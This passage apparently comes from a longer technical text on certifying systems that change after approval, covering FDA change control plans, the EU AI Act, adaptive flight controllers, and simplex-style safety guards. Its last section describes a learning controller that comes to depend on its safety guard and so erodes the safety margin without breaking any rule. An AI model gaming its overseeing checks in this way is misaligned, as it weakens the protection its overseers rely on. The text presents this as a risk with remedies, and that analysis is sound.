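A manufacturer that freezes its model and releases updates may have to ask a regulator to approve each one, and the old version stays in use until the regulator does. Some regulators therefore approve certain future changes together with the product. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests that each must pass. It can then release any version that fits the description and passes the tests, without applying again.

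The main example is the predetermined change control plan of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including software that analyses medical images. Manufacturers can often train a better model on new data, and patients benefit sooner if the regulator has already agreed how to test it. This is a better argument for such plans than the one in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which argues that approving one fixed version is not enough for machine learning because models evolve as they are exposed to new data. That reason is misleading, since a frozen model doesn't evolve when it is exposed to new data.

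### From a discussion paper to a law

Devices reach the US market by three main routes. For the riskiest devices, manufacturers must get premarket approval by showing that the device is safe and effective. More commonly, they file a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices that have no predicate. After using any of these routes, a manufacturer generally has to file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

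The FDA proposed an exception for machine learning in a discussion paper in April 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it later. A device on the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes.

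Section 515C covers all kinds of device, but the FDA wrote guidance for AI first. It published a draft in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), found the final version largely consistent with the draft. The most recent revision is from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. The FDA still asks for the same three parts in its summary of that revision, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

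### What a plan contains

The first part is the description of modifications. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends that it contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A manufacturer might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on the same kind of input, accept images from more types of scanner, or adapt the software to a subgroup of its existing patients. The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA considers most changes to the indications for use, such as which patients and conditions the device is for, too difficult to judge in advance.

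The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. The manufacturer sets the pass criteria beforehand and compares each new version with both the original and the one just before it. The model's developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The protocol also covers how users will learn about a change and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards.

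In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how one change affects another, and describes the cumulative effect of making them all.

If the FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on a plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. If the manufacturer departs from an approved plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded. That makes it illegal to sell across state lines, and the FDA could seize it.

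### A classifier for wrist X-rays

Suppose the FDA clears a program that marks wrist X-rays showing a probable fracture. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the same network on more adult X-rays taken with the same types of machine. The manufacturer keeps a test set of 500 fractured wrists and 1,000 without fractures, all from hospitals that supply no training data.

Each new version must show, with 95% confidence, a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85%. Sensitivity is the share of fractures that the program finds, and specificity is the share of unbroken wrists that it clears. Finding 450 of the 500 fractures isn't enough, because a version with a true sensitivity below 90% could do that by luck. A version with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would find 461 or more in about 5.5% of such tests and 462 or more in about 4%, so the pass mark is 462. The same calculation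 gives a pass mark of 869 for the unbroken wrists. If a version misses either mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the previous version in use.

| Version | Training | Fractures found (of 500) | Unbroken wrists cleared (of 1,000) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 470 | 890 | Cleared by the FDA |
| 2 | More X-rays of adults | 474 | 902 | Released under the plan |
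| 3 | Still more X-rays of adults | 458 | 915 | Failed and not released |
| 4 | X-rays of adults and children, for use on both | 476 | 905 | Outside the plan |

Version 2 passes both tests. The manufacturer records the results, updates the instructions for users, gives the version a new identifier and releases it. Some of the new version's errors may be negative flips, meaning cases that the previous version got right. A plan that sets requirements only for total scores permits these errors, but a manufacturer could add a limit on them.

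Version 3 finds 91.6% of the fractures, which is too few to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 90%. The FDA allows a manufacturer to repeat a failed test only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A damaged image file might qualify.

Version 4 has the best sensitivity, but the manufacturer needs a new application for it. Growth plates in children's bones can look like fractures, and a test set of adults provides no evidence about them. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor that detects when someone becomes unstable and finds that it can now predict instability. The manufacturer can't add prediction to the device's indications under the plan, because nobody agreed how to test it.

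Manufacturers have used these plans. Fibresolve is a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how its developers retrained the frozen model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. They had to show that the updated model met the original requirements for sensitivity and specificity and was no worse than the previous version for particular subgroups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and test data.

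### Automatic updates and changes at one hospital

The FDA's guidance allows for learning in service. It covers changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA says are also known as "continuous learning". A plan must state which changes are automatic and how often to expect them. The FDA accepts that they could happen anywhere from once a year or less to continuously, as the device adapts to new data.

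But the FDA promises only to "consider" plans for automatic changes. It says that such changes add complexity, suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying. Automatic changes also include installing a version that the manufacturer has trained and tested elsewhere, which is still freeze-and-release rather than learning in service.

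A device that learned continuously would still have to meet the rest of the guidance. Each change must pass its tests before anyone relies on it, so the device would need to test itself on labeled images that its learning program couldn't access. The Navy prototype described earlier did something similar with stored images, but it had no labels for the new images it was learning from.

A plan may also allow local changes, which differ between hospitals or patients. The manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify a change. In the FDA's example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition and installs the new model only at the relevant sites.

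Local changes are harder to test because one site has fewer cases. A hospital that sees 50 wrist fractures a year would need ten years to collect 500. With a test set of 50, a version would have to find at least 49 to show a sensitivity of 90% with 95% confidence. A version as good as the original, with a true sensitivity of 94%, would do this only about 19% of the time. The manufacturer could add cases from other hospitals, but these would be weaker evidence about whatever made the local change necessary.

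There appears to be no public record of a cleared device that learns in service. Fibresolve is a frozen model, and in the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer does any retraining. The guidance allows for a learning device, but no public example shows what evidence the FDA would accept.

### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* analyses the 168 machine learning-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 28 (16.7%) had a plan. Radiology accounted for 15 of the 28, followed by neurology with four and anaesthesiology with three.

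Carvalho (2025) gives much lower figures. By the end of 2024, the FDA had authorised 1,016 AI devices, of which 15 had a plan. Including other devices, there were 53 plans in total. The total of 15 contradicts the count of 28 AI devices with plans in 2024 alone, perhaps because the researchers used different records or definitions. Carvalho's share of 1.5% also includes many devices that the FDA authorised before section 515C existed, so it understates how common plans are among new devices.

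A more recent study, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), also found low use. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), most manufacturers of AI devices don't have a plan, which is a "missed opportunity" to improve how the devices perform.

That conclusion depends on why manufacturers don't use plans. Some may not intend to retrain their models. Others may not want the extra work. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) acknowledges that a plan makes the first application more complicated for both the manufacturer and the regulator. It also warns that countries differ in how they have adopted these plans. A manufacturer that sells in several countries might therefore be able to release an update in one but have to wait for approval in another.

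These studies count plans but don't measure whether updates made under them have helped patients. Evidence about the original devices is also scarce. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. A plan requires the manufacturer to compare each new version with the original, but in most cases nobody has measured how much the original helps patients.

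### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar exception that explicitly covers systems that keep learning. It applies to high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before sale and need a new one if the provider later makes a substantial modification.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires this documentation to describe the changes in detail and explain how the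 system will continue to meet the requirements.

It is unclear how specific the description must be. A provider can't list every set of weights a network might learn. It could describe the learning rule exactly, but this might not be enough. The pressure alarm's learning rule fits on one line, yet the alarm missed a slow rise in pressure. Article 43(4) also refers to changes in the system's performance, so an assessor could reasonably ask the provider to show in advance how well the system will work after it has learned.

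For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the Act lets providers carry out their own conformity assessment. In those cases, a provider could plan the changes, assess its own plan and then rely on it. Under the FDA's scheme, the regulator always reviews the plan.

Article 15(4) adds a requirement for systems that continue to learn. Providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The maintenance program described earlier, which stopped sending inspectors to one type of pump, would need a measure like this, such as always assigning some inspections at random.

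Providers don't have to comply with these requirements yet. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by EU product safety laws, which in the Act as adopted include medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It will therefore be some time before assessments show how much learning Article 43(4) allows in practice.

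### Using one test set again and again

A test set becomes less reliable each time the manufacturer uses it. In the wrist example, a version with a sensitivity of exactly 90% has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests ten such versions and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about a third. Retrained versions of the same network tend to miss the same images, so the real chance is probably lower.

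A higher pass mark can compensate for this. If the manufacturer chooses all ten versions before seeing any results, it can divide the 5% risk between them and allow each a 0.5% chance of passing by luck. This raises the pass mark only slightly, from 462 to 467.

In practice, engineers choose the next version after they see the last one's result. Even if they learn only whether it passed, there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of 1,023 over ten tests. Keeping the total risk across all of them below 5% means raising the pass mark to 475. A version as good as the original, with a true sensitivity of 94%, would pass about 94% of the time at 462 but only about 20% of the time at 475, so the manufacturer would reject most of its good updates.

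If the engineers can see which images a version missed, no pass mark based on this calculation is high enough. They might notice that many of the missed fractures are in one small bone and collect more training images of it. The next version would probably get better at finding fractures in that bone, but its score would overstate its improvement on fractures outside the test set.

The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about the data and the results, but it doesn't limit reuse. The most reliable solution is to collect new test images for each release, so that the pass mark can stay at 462 for each test. This is practical for wrist fractures but might take years for a rare disease. A compromise would be to replace part of the test set each time and have people outside the development team run the tests.

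### When small changes add up

Suppose a plan compared each version only with the one before and allowed it to find up to five fewer fractures. After ten releases, the number found could fall from 470 to 420 (84%), even though every release followed the plan. Statisticians call this bio-creep in drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it replaces.

A fixed pass mark prevents this for the total score, as does the FDA's recommended comparison with the original. But performance can still decline gradually for one type of case. Say 20 of the 500 fractures are in the small bone mentioned above, and version 1 finds 18 of them. If each release misses two more of these than the last and finds two more elsewhere, the total stays at 470, but after five more releases the program finds only 8 of the 20.

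Two extra misses could easily be chance, so comparing each version with the previous one might never raise concern, but comparing it with the original would show a fall from 18 to 8. Fibresolve's developers checked subgroups against the previous version, which is enough for a first update because the previous version is the original. For later updates, they would need to check against both, and this would work only for subgroups that someone has thought to count.

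Different kinds of change can also affect each other. A plan that lets the manufacturer make any or all of five changes allows 31 possible combinations, and a fault may appear in only one. Waymo's school-bus fault arose this way, when new predictions interacted with an older feature. This is a good reason to include only a few changes, as the FDA advises, and to test the whole device after each one.

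Section 515C also prevents small changes from adding up across manufacturers. A company claiming that its device is equivalent to another manufacturer's must compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, not a version since changed under a plan. If the FDA later clears a new 510(k) for the changed version, that version can serve as a predicate. When it reviews that 510(k), the FDA will want to know how the device now performs, but it doesn't intend to review again whether the changes made under the plan were adequate.

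### Changes that nobody planned

A plan helps only with changes that the manufacturer foresaw. Suppose a hospital buys a new type of X-ray machine and the wrist classifier begins to miss fractures. Retraining on the new images might solve the problem, but the plan covers only the old machines. The manufacturer would have to submit a new application, and in the meantime the hospital should stop using the classifier on those images.

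Careful drafting can let a plan cover more future changes. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer of software for analysing skin lesions plans to support more smartphones and sets minimum specifications for their cameras. It can then add phones that didn't exist when the FDA approved the plan, as long as they meet the specifications and the software performs as well on them. The plan would not cover adding a thermal camera.

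Manufacturers would like plans to cover more changes. In August 2024, the FDA published separate draft guidance on plans for all types of device, and two industry associations criticised its limits on the changes that a plan could include (McCarty, 2024, *Industry dismayed by limits in FDA's draft guidance for PCCPs*). Their complaint is understandable, since a plan that covers only minor changes may not be worth the work. But a broader plan would require the FDA to approve tests for changes that neither it nor the manufacturer understands well yet.

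A change control plan therefore has the same weakness as the fixed range for the pitch controller, which didn't help after the tail was damaged. But a medical device manufacturer can usually withdraw the device while the regulator considers a new application, whereas the pilot of an aircraft with a damaged tail can't wait for approval.

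## Allowing learning within enforced limits

Some engineers argue that when there is no time to wait for approval, a system may learn in service if they have verified a mechanism that limits the effects of the learning.

Engineers who favor allowing systems to learn in service argue for it in two ways. Control theorists try to prove that the learning rule itself stays stable. Others don't try to prove anything about the learner and instead put a simple guard on its output, so that nobody needs to know what it has learned.

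### A learning rule with a proof

The controller in the FAA study used model reference adaptive control, the classic example of a learning rule with a stability proof. A reference model calculates how the controlled system, called the plant (here an aircraft), should respond to each command. An update law then adjusts the controller using the tracking error, which is the difference between the actual and the ideal response.

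Suppose x is an aircraft's roll rate in degrees per second, r is the roll rate the pilot asks for, and u is the controller's command. Engineers know the form of the equation for the plant but not the value of a, which damage could change:

rate of change of x = ax + u

They want the aircraft to respond like a reference model, m, which gets within 2% of a new command in two seconds:

rate of change of m = −2m + 2r

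The controller sends u = 2r − kx and learns k. If k were exactly a + 2, the aircraft would behave like the model. Write e for the tracking error, x − m, and q for the error in k, which is k − (a + 2). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

rate of change of e = −2e − qx

The update law, with a learning rate c, is:

rate of change of k = c × e × x

If the aircraft rolls to the right faster than the model, e and x are both positive, so k rises and the controller resists the roll more strongly.

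To prove that this is stable, engineers use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. They look for a quantity that is never negative and never grows, much like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Here it is:

V = e²/2 + q²/(2c)

rate of change of V = e(−2e − qx) + qex = −2e²

The terms containing q cancel, which is the reason for choosing this update law. Nobody knows q, but V can't increase whatever its value.

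If a is 1, the right value of k is 3. Suppose k and the tracking error both start at zero. Since V can't grow, k must stay between 0 and 6, and the tracking error can't exceed 3/√c, or 0.3 degrees per second if c is 100. The error also shrinks to zero over time if the pilot's commands are bounded. As with the algebra for the pitch controller, nobody has to test each value of k.

It doesn't guarantee that k ever reaches 3. In level flight x is zero and k stops changing, even if its value is wrong. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains that an adaptive controller needs persistent excitation, meaning enough movement to learn from. Engineers can provide it by adding small test signals to the commands, but the aircraft then flies less steadily.

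### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that *a* stays constant, that the sensor is accurate, and that the aircraft obeys the first equation exactly. Real aircraft meet these assumptions only approximately, and a small discrepancy can matter.

Suppose the sensor reads 0.1 degrees per second too high while the pilot flies straight and level. The command and the reference model are both zero, so the controller treats the whole reading, y, as tracking error. The gain k changes at a rate of cy², which can't be negative, so k can't fall. With a = 1, the reading settles at −0.1/(k − 1). This shrinks toward zero as k grows but never reaches it, so k never stops rising.

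This is harmless under the first equation, where every k above 1 is stable. But suppose the actuator and the sensor each have a lag of a tenth of a second, which the engineers left out of the equation. Any k above about 16 then makes the aircraft roll from side to side in growing swings. If c is 100 and k starts at its correct value of 3, k passes 16 after about 20 minutes of level flight.

Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in the early 1980s that this was a general problem. They analysed and simulated the main adaptive algorithms of the time on plants with fast dynamics that the designers' equations omitted. A sinusoidal command at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance in the measured output, could make the feedback gain (the equivalent of k) drift upwards until the system became unstable. Even a constant disturbance, like the sensor error above, could do this. In their best-known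 example, the simplified system was stable at any positive feedback gain, but the full plant became unstable above about 17. They concluded that engineers couldn't use these algorithms with confidence in practice.

Control theorists responded with several modifications. A dead zone stops the learning when the error is small, leakage pulls the learned value back towards a chosen one, and projection keeps it within fixed limits. In the roll example, a dead zone of 0.1 would stop the drift, because the steady reading is only −0.05 when k is 3. The dead zone weakens the guarantee, since the tracking error may now stay anywhere inside it.

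The maximum error is often unclear too. Jacklin (2006) notes in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that engineers can use Lyapunov theory to show that learning errors are bounded, but can't calculate the maximum without the detailed dynamics of the real system. The roll example gave a maximum only because its dynamics were so simple.

The learning rate, c, is also hard to choose. The bound of 3/√c shrinks as c grows, which favors a high rate, but Jacklin (2008) reports that high rates often cause rapid oscillations, especially with noisy sensors. Finding a good compromise usually requires a detailed simulation, so an assessor of such a controller relies on the simulation as well as the proof.

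Even a stable learner may learn too slowly. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues write in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a system flying an aircraft must learn something useful in as little as a few seconds. They know of no general way to guarantee that it will without assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft's dynamics.

### L1 adaptive control

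Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao introduced L1 adaptive control in 2006 to allow fast learning without oscillations. Their controller predicts the aircraft's response, learns very quickly from the prediction error, and calculates a correction. A low-pass filter then removes the rapid part of the correction before it reaches the actuators. Engineers design this filter beforehand. The learning rate can be very high because the filter determines how much error in the aircraft model the controller can tolerate. Under the theory's assumptions, engineers can also calculate in advance how far the aircraft may depart from the intended response.

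In 2014, Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy, Kumpati Narendra and other control theorists argued that the filter can make tracking worse and that the method offers no real gain in robustness over earlier adaptive controllers with similar modifications. Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley argued that, at high learning rates, some versions behave almost exactly like an ordinary controller with fixed settings.

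This last criticism is damaging for anyone who wants a controller that learns, because if it behaves like a fixed controller, the manufacturer may as well install a fixed one. An assessor would welcome the similarity, because engineers know how to verify a fixed controller.

In 2010, NASA flew an L1 controller on AirSTAR, a remotely piloted jet that is a 5.5% scale model of an airliner. The controller handled simulated failures and changes in stability, but NASA could risk failures with an unmanned model that would be unacceptable on an airliner.

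### The X-15

NASA's X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had far more effect at low altitude than at high, so no single gain suited the whole flight. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* notes that only the third aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96.

The MH-96 had no stability proof. It raised its gain until the control surfaces began a small, steady oscillation, called a limit cycle, and then reduced the gain slightly. This kept the gain close to the highest usable value as conditions changed.

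On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 to a peak altitude of 266,000 feet. According to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, an electrical disturbance during the climb made the aircraft harder to control, and its heading began to drift. The aircraft went into a spin at about 230,000 feet, near Mach 5.

After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into a steep inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle that it could not stop. The control surfaces were already moving as fast as they could, and the gain stayed too high as the aircraft fell into denser air. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA review, describes this as the only flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

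The adaptive controller probably didn't start the accident, but it may have stopped a recovery that was already under way. A method that finds the limit of stability by approaching it leaves little margin if something unexpected happens.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, and designed a replacement that they call provably correct. Their work is good evidence that the theory had improved since 1967, but weaker evidence that a modern controller would survive a failure nobody had foreseen, because they knew what had gone wrong on this flight and could include it in their simulation.

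### The F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System is a better test of modern methods. It flew on a heavily modified F-15 with a pilot on board, and went through two designs. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes the early one, which combined a frozen network that held data about the aircraft's aerodynamics with a second network that learned in flight. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* describes the later one, which no longer tried to work out what had gone wrong and instead corrected the error between the reference model and the aircraft.

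*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports flights of the later design from early 2006. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, had 23 weights in total and could update them 80 times a second. Each network multiplied its inputs by its weights and added the results to the commands of a conventional controller.

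The engineers limited the size of the weights and added a damping term to the learning rule. They also set dead zones on the learning inputs that were 20% wider than the errors they had seen in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The networks ran on a separate research computer, while limits and safety monitors ran on the flight-critical one.

To simulate a failure, the engineers locked the left stabilator, one of two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced only half the usual pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Both pilots gave a 2 for precise tracking when nothing was locked.

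| Locked position of the stabilator | Pilot | Rating without learning | Rating with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Learning gave no consistent improvement. Pilot A found the aircraft more responsive in pitch, and in one case the networks cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. But Pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response sustain each other.

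Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced most of the abnormal roll response to a single weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch network. When they set a second weight to its limit in a mathematical model of the aircraft, it compensated for the first and the normal roll response returned. But in flight the learning never moved the second weight that far, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation.

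The dead zone was meant to keep the system from learning too much, but it also prevented learning that would have helped. A smaller dead zone might have fixed the oscillation but would have made the system more sensitive to small errors, which can cause problems, as the roll example shows.

These flights were consistent with the designers' Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded, but an aircraft can be unpleasant or dangerous to fly even when every error stays within its bound. The proof also left out the pilot, whose corrections were part of the oscillation.

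Pilot A learned too, and his rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between his first and second attempts without help from the networks. Both pilots had begun to move the stick diagonally without realising it, which cancelled some of the unwanted roll. This left less for the networks to improve and may also have affected what they learned.

NASA then tested the networks against a simulated failure that made the aircraft less stable. Burken, Hanson and colleagues later compared improved designs in flight (*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*). These programmes improved understanding of adaptive control but didn't lead directly to a certified product. Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for civil airspace, and the FAA study found the same eight years later.

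### The MD-11 did not learn

Ladkin gives another example, an MD-11 airliner that NASA flew in the 1990s using only its engines for control. The project followed the 1989 crash at Sioux City, where a DC-10 lost all its normal flight controls and the crew had to steer with the throttles. In Ladkin's account, the MD-11's pilots used their usual controls, and a deep neural network that kept learning in flight translated their inputs into engine thrust.

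NASA's own report, *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997), doesn't support this. The control laws it describes are ordinary feedback loops. The pilot selected a direction with an autopilot knob and a climb or descent angle with a thumbwheel. To turn the aircraft, the software compared the selected direction with the actual one, calculated a bank angle, and gave one engine more thrust than the other until the aircraft reached that angle. To make it climb, the software increased the thrust of both wing engines. A flight test engineer could change the gains, so any tuning was done by people.

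A NASA fact sheet likewise describes standard autopilot controls with new programming in the flight and engine computers. Ladkin may have confused this project with the later F-15 work, which used learning networks, though they were much too simple to count as deep.

The MD-11 shows how much a fixed design can do. In 25 hours of flight tests, pilots landed it three times without touching the normal flight controls. But the engineers knew which failure they were preparing for and had time to design and test a response.

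### Guarding the output

Instead of proving the learner stable, engineers can supervise it with a simpler system. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues say that in nearly all cases a non-adaptive controller must supervise the adaptive one, as the safety monitors did on the F-15.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed this idea into the simplex architecture in the 1990s. A complex controller, which nobody has fully verified, normally runs the system. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, is always ready to take over. A switching rule monitors the system's current state and hands over control before the system reaches a state in which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight control software has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

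The switching rule depends on the state of the aircraft or vehicle, not on the complex controller's weights. If the rule and the simple controller are correct, the complex controller can learn anything without making the system unsafe. An assessor can therefore approve the rule and the simple controller, which don't change, and leave the complex controller out of the safety argument.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the idea into a standard practice for drones, ASTM F3269, in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. Under the standard, components around a "complex function" check its inputs, monitor safety, and switch to a recovery function if a limit is reached. Engineers develop these components with conventional assurance and can develop the complex function with less. A developer who follows F3269 must still persuade the aviation authority that these components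 cover every relevant hazard.

The US Air Force uses a guard of this kind to supervise human pilots. Since 2014, F-16s have carried a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. The system uses only the aircraft's path and the terrain, with no information about the pilot's training or state of mind. That is encouraging for guards on learning systems, but terrain is an unusually easy hazard to check because it doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance.

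### When the guard must brake

Suppose a learning controller drives a delivery vehicle, and a guard must stop the vehicle before it hits a stationary obstacle. The vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 10 metres.

A guard that waited until the obstacle was 10 metres away would be too late. It checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to respond. In that half second, the learner may do the worst thing possible, which is to accelerate at the maximum of 2 metres per second squared. For a speed v, a total delay T, a maximum acceleration A, a braking deceleration B and a distance error s, the guard must brake when the measured distance is no more than:

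vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) + s

With a distance error of half a metre, this comes to:

5 + 0.25 + 12.1 + 0.5 = 17.85 metres

If the guard had waited until 10 metres, the vehicle could have hit the obstacle at about 8.6 metres per second, only slightly slower than it was going when the guard intervened.

The sensor's range also limits the speed. At 20 metres per second the vehicle needs almost 55 metres to stop, so if the sensor can detect obstacles only up to 50 metres away, the guard must keep the speed below about 19 metres per second.

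The formula is short enough for an assessor to check by hand, but its inputs can be wrong. On a wet road the vehicle might brake at only 3 metres per second squared. If the guard's formula still used 5, the vehicle could hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. The engineers could always assume the worst road, but the guard would intervene at about 26 metres from the obstacle instead of 18, even on dry roads. If it intervenes too often, the learner has little room to improve anything, and operators may be tempted to switch the guard off.

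### Hazards without a simple check

A guard can act only on what it can sense. A distance sensor might miss a glass door or a hole in the ground. Adding a second type of sensor helps, as long as the two don't miss the same things.

Perception is harder to guard because the guard may need the same ability that the learner is supposed to provide. The robot that kept mistaking steam for a person could have a simple guard that stopped it for any shape. This would be safe, but the robot would still stop for steam every time, so there would be no reason to let it learn. A guard that allowed it to drive through steam would have to tell steam from people, and nobody knows how to write a short, verifiable rule for that. Similarly, a guard that made a robotaxi obey the law on passing school buses would have to recognise the bus and its stop arm.

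Some researchers therefore monitor the learner's confidence. NASA tried this on the F-15 with a tool that Jacklin described in 2006. It used the variance of a network's weights to estimate how well the network was working, without knowing the correct weights. In his example with a 2-degree stabilator failure, confidence in the pitch network was high and the control errors were small. But a confidence measure for pitch alone could not reveal a roll oscillation like Pilot B's.

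The 2023 Navy prototype took a similar approach to images. Goodman and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the original data. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests that the classifier is facing images it can't reliably classify. The monitor could then alert a user, start retraining or shut the system down. In the slower of their two tests, it correctly raised an alarm when versions of the classifier with little or no retraining had begun to fail.

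This is useful engineering, but the monitor is a learned network that no one has verified, so the design isn't the simplex architecture. The researchers also deferred the parts meant to predict and certify future behaviour.

The sparse memory methods tested on language models in 2025 and 2026, mentioned earlier, limit how many weights an update can change but not how much the output can change, so they can't replace a guard.

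### When the backup fails

The simple controller has to work when it takes over, but engineers verify it for a particular aircraft, and damage may change how that aircraft responds. In the earlier pitch example, every gain in the verified range was too low once the tail was damaged. If a learner had found a gain that worked, a guard might have detected an unfamiliar setting or an unusual response and switched to the simple controller, which could no longer control the aircraft.

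The engineers could verify backups for several kinds of damage, as NASA did for the loss of all normal controls on the MD-11. The guard would then have to identify the damage and choose the right backup. If nobody foresaw the damage, leaving the learner in control may be safer, but this gives up the guarantee when it is most needed.

Road vehicles and factory robots are usually easier to protect because they can stop, though stopping isn't always safe, for example on a railway crossing.

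### Learners that adapt to the guard

A guard changes the data the learner learns from. Suppose the delivery vehicle is rewarded for arriving early and penalised for collisions. Because the guard always brakes in time, the vehicle never collides, and driving fast towards obstacles delays it only slightly. The learner may come to rely on the guard for routine braking.

A vehicle that learns to depend on its guard can reduce the safety margin without breaking any rule. Suppose the guard fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If it has to act once a month, engineers can expect a failure about once every 830 years. If the vehicle learns to depend on it 100 times a day, they can expect one every 100 days, even though the guard is as reliable as before each time it acts.

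The simplest remedy is to penalize the learner for every intervention by the guard and to stop the learning if interventions become too frequent. The developer should also make sure the learner doesn't get credit for the guard's actions. If the learner chose to accelerate and the guard braked, the training data should record the acceleration as the learner's action and the braking as the guard's.

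Real-DRL, a descendant of simplex that Yanbing Mao, Yihao Cai and Lui Sha presented in 2025, goes further. A learner trains while controlling a machine, and a controller based on a physical model takes over when the machine approaches the edge of a safe region. The learner trains on that controller's actions as well as its own, so it learns from each intervention how to recover. They tested it on a four-legged robot and on a cart that has to balance a pole.

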